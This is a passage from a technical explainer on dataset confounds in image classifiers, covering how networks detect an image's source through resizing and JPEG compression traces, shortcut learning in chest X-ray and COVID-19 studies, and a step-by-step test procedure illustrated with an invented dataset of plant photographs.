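ConvNeXt V2 assigned 80.8% of the small textures to DataComp and 22.6% of the large ones, whereas a network that ignored size should have treated both groups alike. Size, or the fineness of the pattern after resizing, clearly influences these networks. But a texture contains no people, products or landscapes that could also influence them, so the experiment can't show how much size matters in a real photograph.

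### Removing the traces, and keeping only the traces

To weaken the traces of resizing, Saleknia and Sabokrou resized every image to 112×112 pixels and then enlarged it to 224×224. Accuracy fell from 84.21% to 70.91% for ConvNeXt V2, and by 13 and 18 percentage points for the other two networks.

The fall in accuracy has more than one possible cause. A 112×112 image has a quarter as many pixels as a 224×224 one, so the extra step removes small objects, lettering and facial features along with the traces. It also weakens any remaining JPEG marks. An accuracy of 70.91% is still more than twice that of guessing, so either content matters a good deal or, as Saleknia and Sabokrou acknowledge, some of the traces survived.

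In the earlier study, reducing images to 64×64 pixels lowered the accuracy of Liu and He's network by only 6.3 percentage points. This is puzzling, because it removes more detail than reducing them to 112×112. It should also remove most traces of the original size, since nearly any web image looks crisp at 64×64. One possible reason for the smaller loss is the amount of training data. With a million images per collection, a network may learn enough about content to classify images without those traces, whereas one trained on 10,000 may depend on them more. The studies also prepared their images differently. Liu and He kept each test image's proportions and cut out the centre. If Saleknia and Sabokrou resized whole images to a square, as their description suggests, wide and tall pictures were distorted by different amounts, which would have given their networks another clue to the source.

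They also trained the networks on *residual images*, which they made by shrinking each image to 224×224, enlarging it to its original size, and subtracting the original. ConvNeXt V2 reached 88.46% on the residual images alone, higher than on the images themselves, and the other two networks also improved.

A row of eight pixels shows what a residual contains. Suppose a dark area meets a bright one:

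| Step | Values |
|---|---|
| Original | 20, 20, 20, 80, 80, 80, 80, 80 |
| Shrunk by averaging pairs | 20, 50, 80, 80 |
| Enlarged by repeating values | 20, 20, 50, 50, 80, 80, 80, 80 |
| Enlarged row minus original | 0, 0, 30, −30, 0, 0, 0, 0 |

A residual of a whole photograph loses the flat areas but keeps the outlines of objects and letters, so a network could still recognise a face or a logo in it.

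Residuals also reveal an image's original size more clearly than ordinary images do. A 100-pixel thumbnail loses almost nothing when it is enlarged to 224 pixels and shrunk back, so its residual is nearly blank. A 2,000-pixel photograph loses most of its fine detail when resized to 224 pixels and back, and the residual contains all of that lost detail. A network trained on ordinary 224×224 images never receives it. The 88.46% result shows that the discarded detail identifies the collection very well, but not that networks trained on ordinary images rely on the same information.

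The two teams also disagree about why more training data helps. In Liu and He's experiments, accuracy rose from 72.4% with 10,000 images per collection to 84.7% with a million, which they take as a sign that the network learned general patterns of content. Saleknia and Sabokrou reply that more images give the network a better estimate of each collection's sizes. But they also show that 2,000 images from CC reproduce its size distribution almost perfectly, so a better estimate is unlikely to explain gains beyond 10,000 images. A network might still need more examples to learn to recognise the original size from the pixels.

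### Clustering without labels

Saleknia and Sabokrou propose another way to measure differences in content. They pass the images through DINOv2, a self-supervised encoder, and use a standard algorithm to group the resulting vectors into as many clusters as there are collections, without using the images' collection labels. They then pair each cluster with a collection, choosing the pairing that assigns the most images to their true collection. The following results use the same encoder, first for YFCC, CC and DataComp, and then with two more web collections added.

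| Method | Three collections | Five collections |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 33.33% | 20.00% |
| Clustering | 46.95% | 31.47% |
| Linear classifier on the frozen encoder | 66.91% | 48.89% |
| Encoder's final stage trained further | 85.67% | 70.36% |

They conclude that the collections differ much less in content than supervised tests suggest. Clustering works well when the groups are distinct kinds of object. It reached 81.80% on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes such as cats and trucks.

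However, clustering finds the largest differences between images, which may not be the ones that separate the collections. Suppose each of two collections is half indoor and half outdoor photographs, but people appear in 80% of the first collection and 20% of the second. If the encoder places indoor and outdoor scenes furthest apart, two clusters will follow that division and match the collections only 50% of the time. A classifier that detected people would assign 80% of the images to the right collection from content alone. Saleknia and Sabokrou also tried every number of clusters from two to ten and found that agreement with the collections did not improve as the number grew. This weakens the objection but does not remove it, because ten clusters are few for the variety of images on the web.

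The linear classifier's 66.91% is also hard to interpret. It used the same features as the clustering, so those features contain more information about the collections than the clusters reveal, but some of this information may concern image size. Saleknia and Sabokrou enlarged DataComp images with SwinIR, a program that fills in plausible detail, and tested whether each method could separate the enlarged versions from the originals. A method that responded only to content would score 50%, because the content was the same. The linear classifier scored 76.61%, while clustering scored 50.01%.

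Clustering therefore missed a difference in processing that the linear classifier could detect. This helps if the aim is to exclude processing, but clustering would also miss an equally weak difference in content. Content could therefore contribute more than the clustering result indicates. The linear classifier's result is not a reliable upper limit on that contribution, because more training might extract further content from the images.

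### What the dispute leaves open

The datasets certainly differ partly in content. In the correctly clustered images, Saleknia and Sabokrou found people, clothing and indoor scenes in CC, product pictures and logos in DataComp, and landscapes and streets in YFCC. They confirmed these themes with an automatic labelling method, but chose its labels after looking at the same images. Participants in Liu and He's study provide better support, because they had independently mentioned clothing for CC, products on white backgrounds for DataComp and scenery for YFCC. Two of them also mentioned high resolution as a sign of YFCC.

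Neither team measured how much of the accuracy depends on content, size or compression, and the pattern of mistakes fits more than one explanation. Liu and He tested 20 combinations of three collections, and 16 gave more than 80% accuracy. The other four are the only ones that include both DataComp and LAION. These two collections probably have similar content, because both draw on Common Crawl and select images with similar methods, but Saleknia and Sabokrou found that their images are also very similar in size.

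Size and compression are hard to separate because resizing also changes the spacing of JPEG's block edges, so images from two sources with identical JPEG settings can still carry different compression traces. A fairer test would measure how far accuracy falls when images from all collections share the same original size and JPEG settings. Ramos and colleagues found that JPEG compression had a larger effect than resizing in their experiments with frozen encoders, so there is no reason to assume that size always matters more.

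### X-rays that identify the hospital

In the web collections, the network had to predict the source. In medical data, the source is often a hidden clue to the diagnosis, because some hospitals treat many more patients with a given disease than others.

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American sources: the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. The labels marked 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images as pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at NIH and 1.0% in Indiana.

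A network trained to identify the source was right for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH test images and 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai. It recognised 95.59% of the Indiana images. Anyone who knew only the hospital could already predict pneumonia fairly well. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen image with pneumonia ranks above one without it, with ties counting as half. If a rule ranks every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, this works out as

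$$\text{AUC}=\frac{a+b}{2}$$

where $a$ is the share of pneumonia images that come from Mount Sinai and $b$ is the share of the other images that come from NIH. In the full data, $a$ is 0.915 and $b$ is 0.799, which gives 0.857. Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 for this rule on their test images.

They then trained a pneumonia network on images from both hospitals. Its AUC was 0.931 on new images from the two hospitals combined, but 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on the NIH images alone. Networks trained at a single hospital did about as well on that hospital's own images, with AUCs of 0.802 at Mount Sinai and 0.750 at NIH. Training on both hospitals therefore hardly improved the recognition of pneumonia within either one. Most of the apparent gain came from ranking patients at one hospital above patients at the other.

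To test whether a classifier would use the hospital as a shortcut, Zech and colleagues drew five training groups, each with 10,000 patients from Mount Sinai and 10,000 from NIH. They kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5% but varied how the cases were divided between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate, NIH | AUC, new images from both hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
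| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more the hospital predicted pneumonia, the better the networks did on images from the same two hospitals. On the Indiana images, every unequal group did worse than the balanced one. The gains are well established, but the losses are less precise because only 39 of the Indiana images showed pneumonia. The 95% confidence intervals are 0.552 to 0.730 for the first Indiana result and 0.645 to 0.819 for the balanced group. Still, the pattern is what a shortcut should produce, and it matches what Stojnić and colleagues later found when they linked JPEG settings to ImageNet classes.

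### What gave the hospital away

Radiographers include small metal markers in X-rays to distinguish left from right, and the markers differ between hospitals. Zech and colleagues found that these markers strongly influenced their network's predictions of which hospital an X-ray came from.

The network also had clues other than the markers. In an average NIH image, about 36 of the 49 regions in the network's final map identified the hospital with at least 95% certainty. This suggests a mark spread across the image, as compression artefacts would be, although each region can also respond to pixels elsewhere in the image, including the marker.

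At Mount Sinai, another network distinguished X-rays taken on the inpatient wards from those taken in the emergency department without error in 6,254 test images. The researchers inspected the images by hand and found that the wards used portable Konica Minolta scanners, while the emergency department used Fujifilm scanners. The archive stored the Fujifilm images with black and white reversed and with distinctive text. Pneumonia was more common on the wards than in the emergency department (41.1% compared with 32.8%), so even a dataset from one hospital can contain a correlation between label and source.

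Zech and colleagues mention image compression, along with acquisition and other processing, as a subtle difference that the networks could use, but they did not test it. They also could not separate the effects of the image files from those of the patients. The average age was 63 at Mount Sinai and 47 at NIH, and most of the Mount Sinai images were portable scans of patients too unwell to go to the radiology department. The labels differed as well, because the program that labelled Mount Sinai's reports counted pneumonia as present even when a radiologist had only raised it as a possibility. The study shows that hospital identity can act as a shortcut, but not whether compression contributes to it.

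### COVID-19 images from journals

X-rays of COVID-19 patients were scarce in early 2020, so many researchers collected them from journal articles and websites, and took images of patients without COVID-19 from existing hospital archives. In the resulting datasets, each class came entirely from its own source or group of sources, so the source predicted the diagnosis perfectly.

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) reproduced this design in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* by combining 408 COVID-19 images from a public online repository with 112,120 images from NIH. The networks did very well on held-out images from the same sources but lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region in Spain. Simpler networks did not generalise any better.

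The loss might instead have arisen because journals tend to print clear examples of a disease, whereas the Spanish hospitals had labelled patients by laboratory tests, whether or not the X-ray showed anything. DeGrave and colleagues therefore repeated the evaluation, counting a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, but the loss remained.

DeGrave and colleagues next edited the images. Swapping the left-right markers between a positive and a negative X-ray moved the networks' predictions towards the class in which each marker was more common, and did so more than swapping random patches of the same size. Moving the collarbone region to the top edge of the picture made the networks more likely to predict COVID-19. Markers and patient positioning therefore influenced the decisions. The researchers conclude that only a minority of the networks' performance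 came from real signs of the disease.

Maguolo and Nanni (2020), in *A Critic Evaluation of Methods for COVID-19 Automatic Detection from X-Ray Images*, reached a similar conclusion by blacking out the centre of each X-ray to hide the lungs and training classifiers on what remained. The results were similar to those with the lungs visible. The classifiers evidently did not need the lungs, but the experiment does not show whether they used markers, body position or the way the file had been processed.

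File processing could plausibly reveal an image's source. *Deep Learning Models May Spuriously Classify Covid-19 from X-ray Images* (2021) reports that many of the widely used COVID-19 images came from PDF versions of articles and had been shrunk and processed in unknown ways. They also had three colour channels, although X-rays are grey. Publishers often compress images when they produce PDFs, so these images could easily contain stronger JPEG traces than the hospital images. None of these studies changed only the compression and measured the effect on the diagnosis.

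In some datasets, the patients also differed between classes. *Classification of COVID-19 on chest X-Ray images using Deep Learning model* (2021) describes a comparison set of children's X-rays, while the COVID-19 images came mostly from adults. A network could separate these classes by the size and shape of the chest, which recompressing every file at the same setting would not change.

### Sharpness and contrast

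Differences in sharpness and contrast affect the whole X-ray, so they can't be cut out the way markers and arrows can. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (Zhang, Griner and colleagues, 2023) looked for these less visible differences.

They randomly divided 46,894 normal X-rays from one hospital into two groups, changed the sharpness of one group, and trained a network to tell the groups apart. Since none of the X-rays showed visible disease, the network could learn only about sharpness. They trained a second network in the same way for contrast.

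Before using these networks, the researchers checked them on COVID-19 data from Henry Ford Health, an American hospital group. The positive and negative images came from the same hospitals and period, so neither network should have been able to separate the classes. The AUCs were close to chance, at 0.56 for sharpness and 0.48 for contrast. When the researchers changed the sharpness or contrast of one class, the relevant network separated the classes perfectly.

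They then applied the networks to four other COVID-19 collections, with these AUCs:

| Collection | Sharpness network | Contrast network |
|---|---|---|
| COVIDx, assembled by computer scientists | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| University of Wisconsin | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| BIMCV, 11 Spanish hospitals | 0.47 | 0.56 |
| MIDRC, many institutions | 0.45 | 0.53 |

Sharpness or contrast alone could predict the diagnosis well only in COVIDx. A COVID-19 classifier trained on COVIDx had an AUC of 1.00 on its own test images, but only 0.57 to 0.61 on the other three collections. A classifier trained on the Henry Ford images had an AUC of 0.78 on its own test images and scored 0.75 to 0.79 elsewhere.

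This is strong evidence that COVIDx contains a difference in image quality that a classifier could exploit. It is weaker evidence that the COVIDx classifier used that difference, because Zhang and colleagues did not equalise sharpness and contrast and then retrain it. The result also does not identify the cause of the difference, though they suggest scanners, image-processing software and hospital procedures. Strong JPEG compression and enlarging a small picture also remove fine detail, so a network that measures sharpness might respond to either.

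The Spanish data also show how much the way a dataset combines its sources matters. DeGrave and colleagues paired COVID-19 images from BIMCV with negative images from PadChest, an older archive from a hospital in the same region. Networks trained on this combination again did well on their own test images and poorly elsewhere, so using sources from the same region did not solve the problem. Zhang and colleagues took both positive and negative images from BIMCV and found little difference in sharpness or contrast between the two groups.

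### Differences between patients

A classifier's results at a new hospital are not enough to show whether it learned a shortcut, such as recognising the hospital its training images came from. In *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images*, Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues (2022) trained networks to recognise a collapsed lung in X-rays from CheXpert, a large Stanford dataset. With the largest training set, the AUC was 0.810 on CheXpert and 0.744 on NIH images.

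Doctors often treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, a tube visible on the X-ray. When all the patients with a collapsed lung had drains, the network's AUC rose to 0.847 on CheXpert and 0.811 on NIH images. When none had them, it fell to 0.767 and 0.655. The shortcut worked at both hospitals because doctors at both use drains, so testing at a second hospital would not expose it. Such a network is least reliable for patients with an untreated collapsed lung, who need the diagnosis most.

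A patient's sex can cause a similar problem. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could still recognise sex in X-rays from hospitals outside their training data. If COVID-19 was more common among men in both the training data and the outside hospitals, a classifier could use sex as a shortcut and still appear to generalise.

In 2026, Müller and Berens studied this kind of confound with more than 100,000 CheXpert training images. The task was to detect fluid around the lungs, and the correlated attribute was the patient's sex. All the images came from Stanford, so their experiment separates differences between patients from differences between hospitals, which the earlier comparisons of archives could not do. It does not separate the effects of scanner and compression.

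The source of a brain scan can be identified even when there is no apparent JPEG compression confound. Saleknia and Sabokrou cite work by Wachinger and colleagues, who identified which dataset a magnetic resonance scan came from with 71.5% accuracy. Adjusting the data to reduce differences between sites made the source harder to identify while preserving biological variation. A hospital dataset may therefore need correction for scanner differences even when every file has the same compression.

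## How to test a dataset and a classifier for a compression confound

The hospital studies showed that networks can recognise where an X-ray came from. They did not show whether compression helps networks do so or whether compression changes a diagnosis, and these questions need different tests.

A compression trace is *detectable* if some method can recover it from the file, the pixels or the vectors inside a network. A classifier *uses* the trace if changing it changes the predictions. A classifier can use only detectable traces, and it may ignore some of those.

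*Detecting Shortcut Learning for Fair Medical AI using Shortcut Testing* (2022) compared medical classifiers that encoded patients' age about equally well. Another model could estimate age from them with an average error of 8.5 to 9.5 years. Performance differed by about 1.6% per decade of patients' age in the classifiers trained on balanced data, and by about 47% in those trained on biased data. How well a classifier encodes an attribute therefore does not show how much its performance depends on that attribute. The same caution applies to the linear classifiers that Ramos and colleagues used to identify JPEG settings.

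A classifier with good test results can still contain a trace of the confound. Müller and Berens found differences between their models' internal representations that did not appear in the classification results. A trace that does not affect one classifier's predictions may affect the results when someone reuses those representations for another task.

This procedure starts with the checks that take the least work. Steps 1 to 4 look for compression traces, and steps 5 and 6 test whether the classifier uses them.

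| Step | What goes in | What comes out | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Tabulate the files | Headers, dimensions, file sizes, labels | File properties by class | Compression before the last save |
| 2. Predict the class from the table | The same values, without pixels | Accuracy compared with chance | Whether the pixels carry the same information |
| 3. Estimate earlier compression | Pixels | A likely compression history for each image | Traces that later processing has erased |
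| 4. Train on stripped images | Blank corners, shuffled patches or residuals | Accuracy without recognisable objects | Which mark of the source is responsible |
| 5. Recompress test images | The classifier, and each picture at two settings | The change in its answers | Reliance on other shortcuts |
| 6. Test on a new source | The classifier, and labelled images from elsewhere | Accuracy and the pattern of errors | The cause of a fall in accuracy |

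### An invented dataset of 1,000 photographs

Suppose the botanist now has 500 photographs of species A and 500 of its lookalike, species B. The photo-sharing site supplied 450 photographs of A and 50 of B, and the museum archive supplied the rest. The site compresses at quality 40 and the archive at quality 97. An assistant later re-saved all the files at quality 95 to make them uniform.

The botanist divides the photographs into five parts and trains her classifier five times, leaving out a different part each time. Every answer therefore comes from a network that has not seen the photograph. The results look good:

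| | Answered A | Answered B |
|---|---|---|
| Species A | 453 | 47 |
| Species B | 44 | 456 |

Accuracy is 90.9%, and the errors are almost equally divided between the species.

### Steps 1 and 2: reading the files

For each file, the botanist records the format, quantisation tables, chroma subsampling, dimensions and bytes per pixel (file size divided by number of pixels). She also estimates the quality factor from the tables, for which *Determining JPEG Image Standard Quality Factor from the Quantization Tables* (2018) provides code. Because quality scales differ between programs, she counts the distinct tables as well.

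| | Species A | Species B |
|---|---|---|
| Format | JPEG | JPEG |
| Quantisation tables | One set | The same set |
| Estimated quality | 95 | 95 |
| Dimensions | 1,024×768 | 1,024×768 |
| Median bytes per pixel | 0.41 | 0.58 |

Only the bytes per pixel differ. Earlier strong compression could explain this, because an image that has lost its fine detail needs less space even at quality 95. But B's photographs might also contain more foliage, which takes up more space than sky.

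She next trains a small decision tree to predict the species from these values alone, and it is right for 71% of the photographs. Guessing would be right for 50%, because the two classes are the same size. If they weren't, she would compare the tree's accuracy with that of always choosing the larger class. To see how accurate the tree could be by chance, she shuffles the species labels and repeats the training 1,000 times. No shuffled run exceeds 56%. She also never splits photographs from the same session between the training and test data, so the tree can't score well by recognising a session.

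*Format-Controlled Multi-Scale JPEG Compression Response Analysis for Image-Level Forgery Screening* (2026) found that file extension, file size and resolution alone could separate authentic from tampered images with an AUC of up to 0.92 in CASIA v2.0, a dataset used to train detectors of tampered photographs. All but 54 of its 7,491 authentic images are JPEGs, while 3,059 of its 5,123 tampered images are TIFFs. The published counts imply that the extension alone gives an AUC of about 0.80, because 60% of the tampered images have an extension that no authentic image has, and most of the rest have the same extension as nearly all the authentic images. The paper therefore reports separate results for the JPEGs alone and for versions of the dataset with every file re-saved at one quality setting.

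An image classifier is not given the file extension, so a high score in step 2 may exaggerate the risk. In the botanist's dataset, the assistant's re-saving may instead make the score understate the risk.

### Step 3: estimating earlier compression

The site's compression left gaps in the coefficient histograms. For $S_{00}$, which records a block's average brightness, the quantisation step is 20 at quality 40 and 2 at quality 95. This coefficient can take any even value in a photograph saved only at quality 95, but it takes almost only multiples of 20 in one that came through the site. The archive's compression used a step of 1, so it left no comparable gaps.

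*In-Depth DCT Coefficient Distribution Analysis for First Quantization Estimation* (2020) presents one of many methods for estimating the earlier quantization table from such gaps in the DCT coefficient histogram. If the files were now PNGs, the botanist could use Fan and de Queiroz's method. If someone had cropped them, she would have to search for the old 8×8 block grid, and if someone had shrunk them a lot, she might find nothing.

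She looks for the gaps in all 1,000 photographs:

| | Earlier strong compression found | Not found |
|---|---|---|
| Species A | 433 | 67 |
| Species B | 57 | 443 |

This result alone predicts the species correctly for 87.6% of the photographs, much better than the file properties did. Cramér's V is 0.75, close to the 0.80 between source and species.

The botanist knows the sources, so she can check the estimates. The method correctly detected strong compression in 480 of the site's 500 photographs and wrongly detected it in 10 from the archive. If she had no source records, she should first test the method on photographs of both species that she has compressed herself. If it produced more false alarms for plants with smooth leaves, for example, the estimates could show a correlation between species and compression that isn't in the dataset.

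### Step 4: training without the plants

A classifier that can still predict a plant's species from pictures with no visible plant must be using something other than the plant. *Identifying bias in CNN image classification using image scrambling and transforms* (2025) describes earlier experiments with classifiers trained on small, seemingly blank pieces of background. These classifiers scored well above chance on several object-recognition datasets. The effect was much greater in datasets photographed in controlled settings than in those gathered from the web, such as ImageNet.

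For photographs with no blank background, *Identifying Bias in Deep Neural Networks Using Image Transforms* (2024) proposes transforming the whole image with Fourier transforms, wavelets, median filters or combinations of them. Two other options are shuffling patches of the image and subtracting a blurred copy to leave the residual. Patches should align with the JPEG grid and have sides that are multiples of 8 pixels, so that shuffling keeps the blocks whole.

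Blank corners are the easiest to interpret, because shuffled patches still show leaf texture and residuals still show outlines. The botanist cuts a 64×64-pixel corner from each photograph and trains a classifier on the corners. The classifier predicts the correct species for 84% of them.

Even a corner can contain a clue such as soil or the museum's backing paper. Ramos and colleagues chose a 95% mask by checking how much of an image they had to hide before encoders could no longer recognise its content. The botanist can also test one source at a time. On the archive's photographs alone, the corner classifier's AUC for telling A from B is 0.51, so its success on the full dataset came from recognising the source. It may be detecting compression, but it could also be detecting sharpening applied by the site.

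Training a network to predict the source from whole photographs would be less informative. A network that recognised the plants perfectly would predict the right source for 90% of the photographs without detecting any trace of the source itself. In *Data AUDIT*, Pavlak, Drenkow and colleagues (2023) demonstrated this problem by labelling some skin-lesion images as having an artefact, more often when the lesion was malignant, without changing the images. Networks trained to detect the artefact did much better than chance because they could recognise malignancy.

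The solution is to measure how well the network detects a trace among images of the same class. If $T$ is the trace, $\hat T$ the network's prediction of it and $Y$ the class, the relevant quantity is

$$I(\hat T;T\mid Y)=H(\hat T\mid Y)-H(\hat T\mid T,Y)$$

where $H$ measures uncertainty. For the imaginary artefact, this was indistinguishable from zero. For the botanist, it means asking whether a network can tell the site's photographs of A from the archive's photographs of A.

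### Step 5: recompressing the same pictures

The botanist now knows that the trace is detectable. To find out whether her classifier uses it, she first divides the confusion table by source:

| | Answered A | Answered B | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Species A, site | 432 | 18 | 96% |
| Species A, archive | 21 | 29 | 42% |
| Species B, site | 26 | 24 | 48% |
| Species B, archive | 18 | 432 | 96% |

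Accuracy is 96% when a species comes from its usual source and 45% when it does not. Müller and Berens similarly tested their models on data with the training correlation reversed. The table does not prove that compression is responsible, though, because the archive's photographs of A may also be older or show dried plants.

She therefore makes two versions of each of the archive's 500 photographs, starting from the museum's own files. She saves the light version at quality 95, and the heavy version at quality 40 and then at quality 95. The heavy version then has the same compression history as the site's photographs, and differs from the light version only in the extra save at quality 40.

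The test has to include images of both species. If the botanist tested only images of A, compression might seem to help recognition, and if she tested only images of B, the fall in accuracy would look like ordinary damage from compression. Even if the predictions for both species shift towards A, the result is not conclusive, because compression could remove the fine leaf hairs that distinguish B.

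To measure that effect, she trains a *matched classifier* on 200 photographs, with 50 from each combination of species and source, so that compression does not predict the species. She also trains another classifier on 200 photographs in the original proportions. It behaves much like her full classifier, so the smaller training set does not explain the differences below.

As a further control, she blurs the light version of each photograph until its average squared pixel error matches the heavy version's, then saves it at quality 95. The table shows how often each classifier outputs A.

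| | Light version | Heavy version | Blurred version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her classifier, species A | 42% | 94% | 50% |
| Her classifier, species B | 4% | 52% | 8% |
| Matched classifier, species A | 80% | 76% | 74% |
| Matched classifier, species B | 18% | 24% | 26% |

The matched classifier becomes slightly worse at recognising both species after compression, which is what a loss of detail should do. Her own classifier moves strongly towards A for both. If $p$ is the share of photographs that a classifier labels A, the effect beyond ordinary damage is approximately

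$$R=\left(p_{\text{heavy}}-p_{\text{light}}\right)_{\text{own}}-\left(p_{\text{heavy}}-p_{\text{light}}\right)_{\text{matched}}$$

For species A, $R$ is (0.94 − 0.42) − (0.76 − 0.80), or 0.56. For species B, it is (0.52 − 0.04) − (0.24 − 0.18), or 0.42. This calculation assumes that lost detail would affect the two classifiers similarly.

The blur harms the matched classifier about as much as compression does, but hardly changes her classifier's predictions. This suggests that her classifier responds to something specific to JPEG. A strong response to blur would have been harder to interpret, because blur also removes high frequencies and would affect a classifier that used missing detail to identify the site. In that case, adding noise of equal size would be a useful extra control.

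Because every photograph appears in both versions, the botanist can also count how many of the classifier's answers change. Of the 450 photographs of B, the answer changes from B to A for 218 after compression, and from A to B for two. Random variation would produce similar numbers in each direction. She should also compare the classifier's scores, because a score can change a lot without changing the answer. If neither the answers nor the scores changed, she would still need to try other compression settings, because she would have tested only one.

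Comparing the compression of correctly and incorrectly classified images cannot replace this test. Singh and colleagues found that the images their system misclassified had fewer bytes per pixel than those it classified correctly (0.2574 compared with 0.3589). But the real photographs in their dataset were more strongly compressed than the fakes, so a system that made most of its mistakes on photographs would show the same difference even if it did not use compression.

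### When no uncompressed original exists

The test should also run in the other direction, from heavy compression to light. In the bird experiment, the researchers could do this because they had kept the original photographs. The botanist has only the site's compressed files, and re-saving them at a higher quality does not restore the information that compression removed.

Her best option is to ask the photographers for their camera files. Suppose she gets 40 for species A, and her classifier labels 38 of the site's versions as A but only 17 of the versions she makes from the camera files with light compression. She has to reproduce any resizing or sharpening the site applied, so that the two sets differ only in compression.

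If she has no camera files, she can use other photographs of the same species, as she did with the archive's 50 photographs of A. If the archive had none, she could photograph both species herself in an uncompressed format and save every picture at both settings.

If each species comes entirely from one source, the dataset also has no balanced subset for training a matched classifier. She could instead compress all the archive's photographs at the site's setting and train on those together with the site's files. Grommelt and colleagues similarly compressed the fakes to match the photographs. The match is approximate because this adds an extra round of compression to the archive's files. The classifier is also trained only on heavily compressed images, so lightly compressed test images differ from its training data.

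Another option is to compress all the test images more strongly than either source did. This hides much of the difference, but it removes detail from every photograph, and files with different compression histories may still not match exactly. The result is useful only when compared with that of a matched classifier.

Removing JPEG artefacts with software provides weaker evidence, because the software fills in lost detail with estimates and may introduce new artefacts. If the classifier's output then changes, the cause could be the removal of the JPEG artefacts or the detail the software added.

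### Step 6: testing on a new source

The botanist finally collects 100 photographs of each species from a phone app that saves every image at a compression setting similar to the site's. Her classifier recognises 93 of the photographs of A but only 45 of B, for an accuracy of 69%. The matched classifier recognises 78 of A and 76 of B, for an accuracy of 77%, although it was trained on a fifth as much data.

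The app's heavy compression should push a classifier with this shortcut towards A, and the errors are in that direction. But lighting or the season could also push the answers towards A, so she should repeat the recompression test on some of the new photographs.

A good result would not rule out a compression shortcut either, because the new source might have the same correlation. This happened with the chest drains that appeared in X-rays from both Stanford and NIH. She should therefore run steps 1 to 3 on the new files before interpreting the accuracy.

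### Published audits of datasets

Some published methods automate parts of this procedure. *Data AUDIT* gives every recorded attribute of a dataset two scores. *Utility* is how much information the attribute provides about the label, and *detectability* is how well a network can recover the attribute from images with the same label. An attribute that scores high on both is a possible shortcut if it has no legitimate connection with the task.

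Pavlak and colleagues tested the method on JPEG compression, using 7,387 skin lesion images from HAM10000. They compressed 1,000 images at quality 30, choosing malignant lesions more often than benign ones, and trained networks to recognise malignancy. For the worst-case test set, they reversed the link between compression and malignancy, compressing every benign image and no malignant ones. As the link in the training data became stronger, AUC on this test set fell rapidly to below 0.5, meaning the networks ranked lesions worse than chance.

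In a further experiment, they tried 36 combinations of artefact and correlation strength, and the method correctly reported 32 as detectable. The four it missed all used compression at quality 90, which had practically no effect on the classifiers (an average change in AUC of 0.0003). The misses therefore give little reason to doubt the method. Compression at quality 90 could still affect other classifiers, because some of the encoders tested by Ramos and colleagues, which were trained on far more images, could distinguish equally mild settings.

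Among HAM10000's real attributes, data source was the greatest concern, ahead of skin tone and the presence of a ruler or ink markings. The images come from two sites, and Pavlak and colleagues did not determine which differences between the sites the networks could detect.

In *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (2025), Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues extended the method to text and tables under the name G-AUDIT. They also applied it to ISIC 2019, a set of 25,331 skin-lesion images, to find which attributes could help separate malignant from benign lesions.

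| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Anatomical location | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The audit found that file properties such as the original height and width of the images remained highly detectable even after the researchers resized them all to 224×224 pixels. Drenkow and colleagues suggest that these attributes are proxies for the camera or the clinic.

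The utility values look small and are hard to compare between datasets. To show what they mean in practice, the researchers added an easily visible mark with the same utility to the images, then reversed its link with the diagnosis at test time. AUC fell by about 0.2. This drop is an approximate upper limit for a classifier that exploits such an attribute, and does not measure how much any existing classifier depends on image size.

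The ISIC audit did not include compression among its attributes. Both methods examine only recorded attributes, so the botanist would have to add the quality factor from step 1 and the estimated history from step 3. She could then rank compression alongside everything else she knows about the photographs. She would still need the recompression test to find out if a particular classifier uses compression.

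### Automated searches for errors

Other tools start with a trained classifier and search for *error slices*, groups of similar images on which the classifier makes unusually many mistakes. *GH-ESD* (2025) explains that most of these tools group images by the vectors inside a network or by descriptive tags. The usual benchmarks contain misleading cues that people can see, such as the land or water backgrounds in Waterbirds.

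Several recent tools follow this pattern. *CB-SLICE* (2026) describes error slices with keywords and was evaluated on Waterbirds and on CelebA, a set of face photographs. *UNBOX* (2026) needs only a classifier's output probabilities to describe in words the cues the classifier relies on. Retraining with the groups UNBOX found in Waterbirds gave 88.6% accuracy on the worst-performing group.

*S²COPE* (2026) found a real shortcut in skin-lesion images, where coloured calibration patches appear with benign lesions. Without being told about the patches, it produced descriptions such as "orange circular marker". When the researchers inserted a patch into images of malignant lesions that the classifier had recognised, the classifier got 74.9% of them wrong. After they filtered the training data and retrained the classifier's final part, the error rate fell to 59.9%.

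A difference between quality 40 and quality 95 may be harder to put into words than a coloured patch, but a tool could still find it if the quality factor were available as data. *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation* (2026) describes a framework that can combine images with reports or metadata, although it defines slices by visible or meaningful attributes. As of October 2026, there appear to be no reports of a tool of this kind finding a compression confound.

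Grouping images by their frequencies is a more promising approach. Halimi, Themyr and Abreu (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis*, argue that descriptive attributes and network vectors can both miss low-level differences. They calculate the Fourier transform $F$ of each X-ray, which gives the strength of its wave patterns, and average the strengths over all patterns of the same fineness:

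$$P(r)=\frac{1}{|\Omega(r)|}\sum_{(u,v)\in\Omega(r)}|F(u,v)|$$

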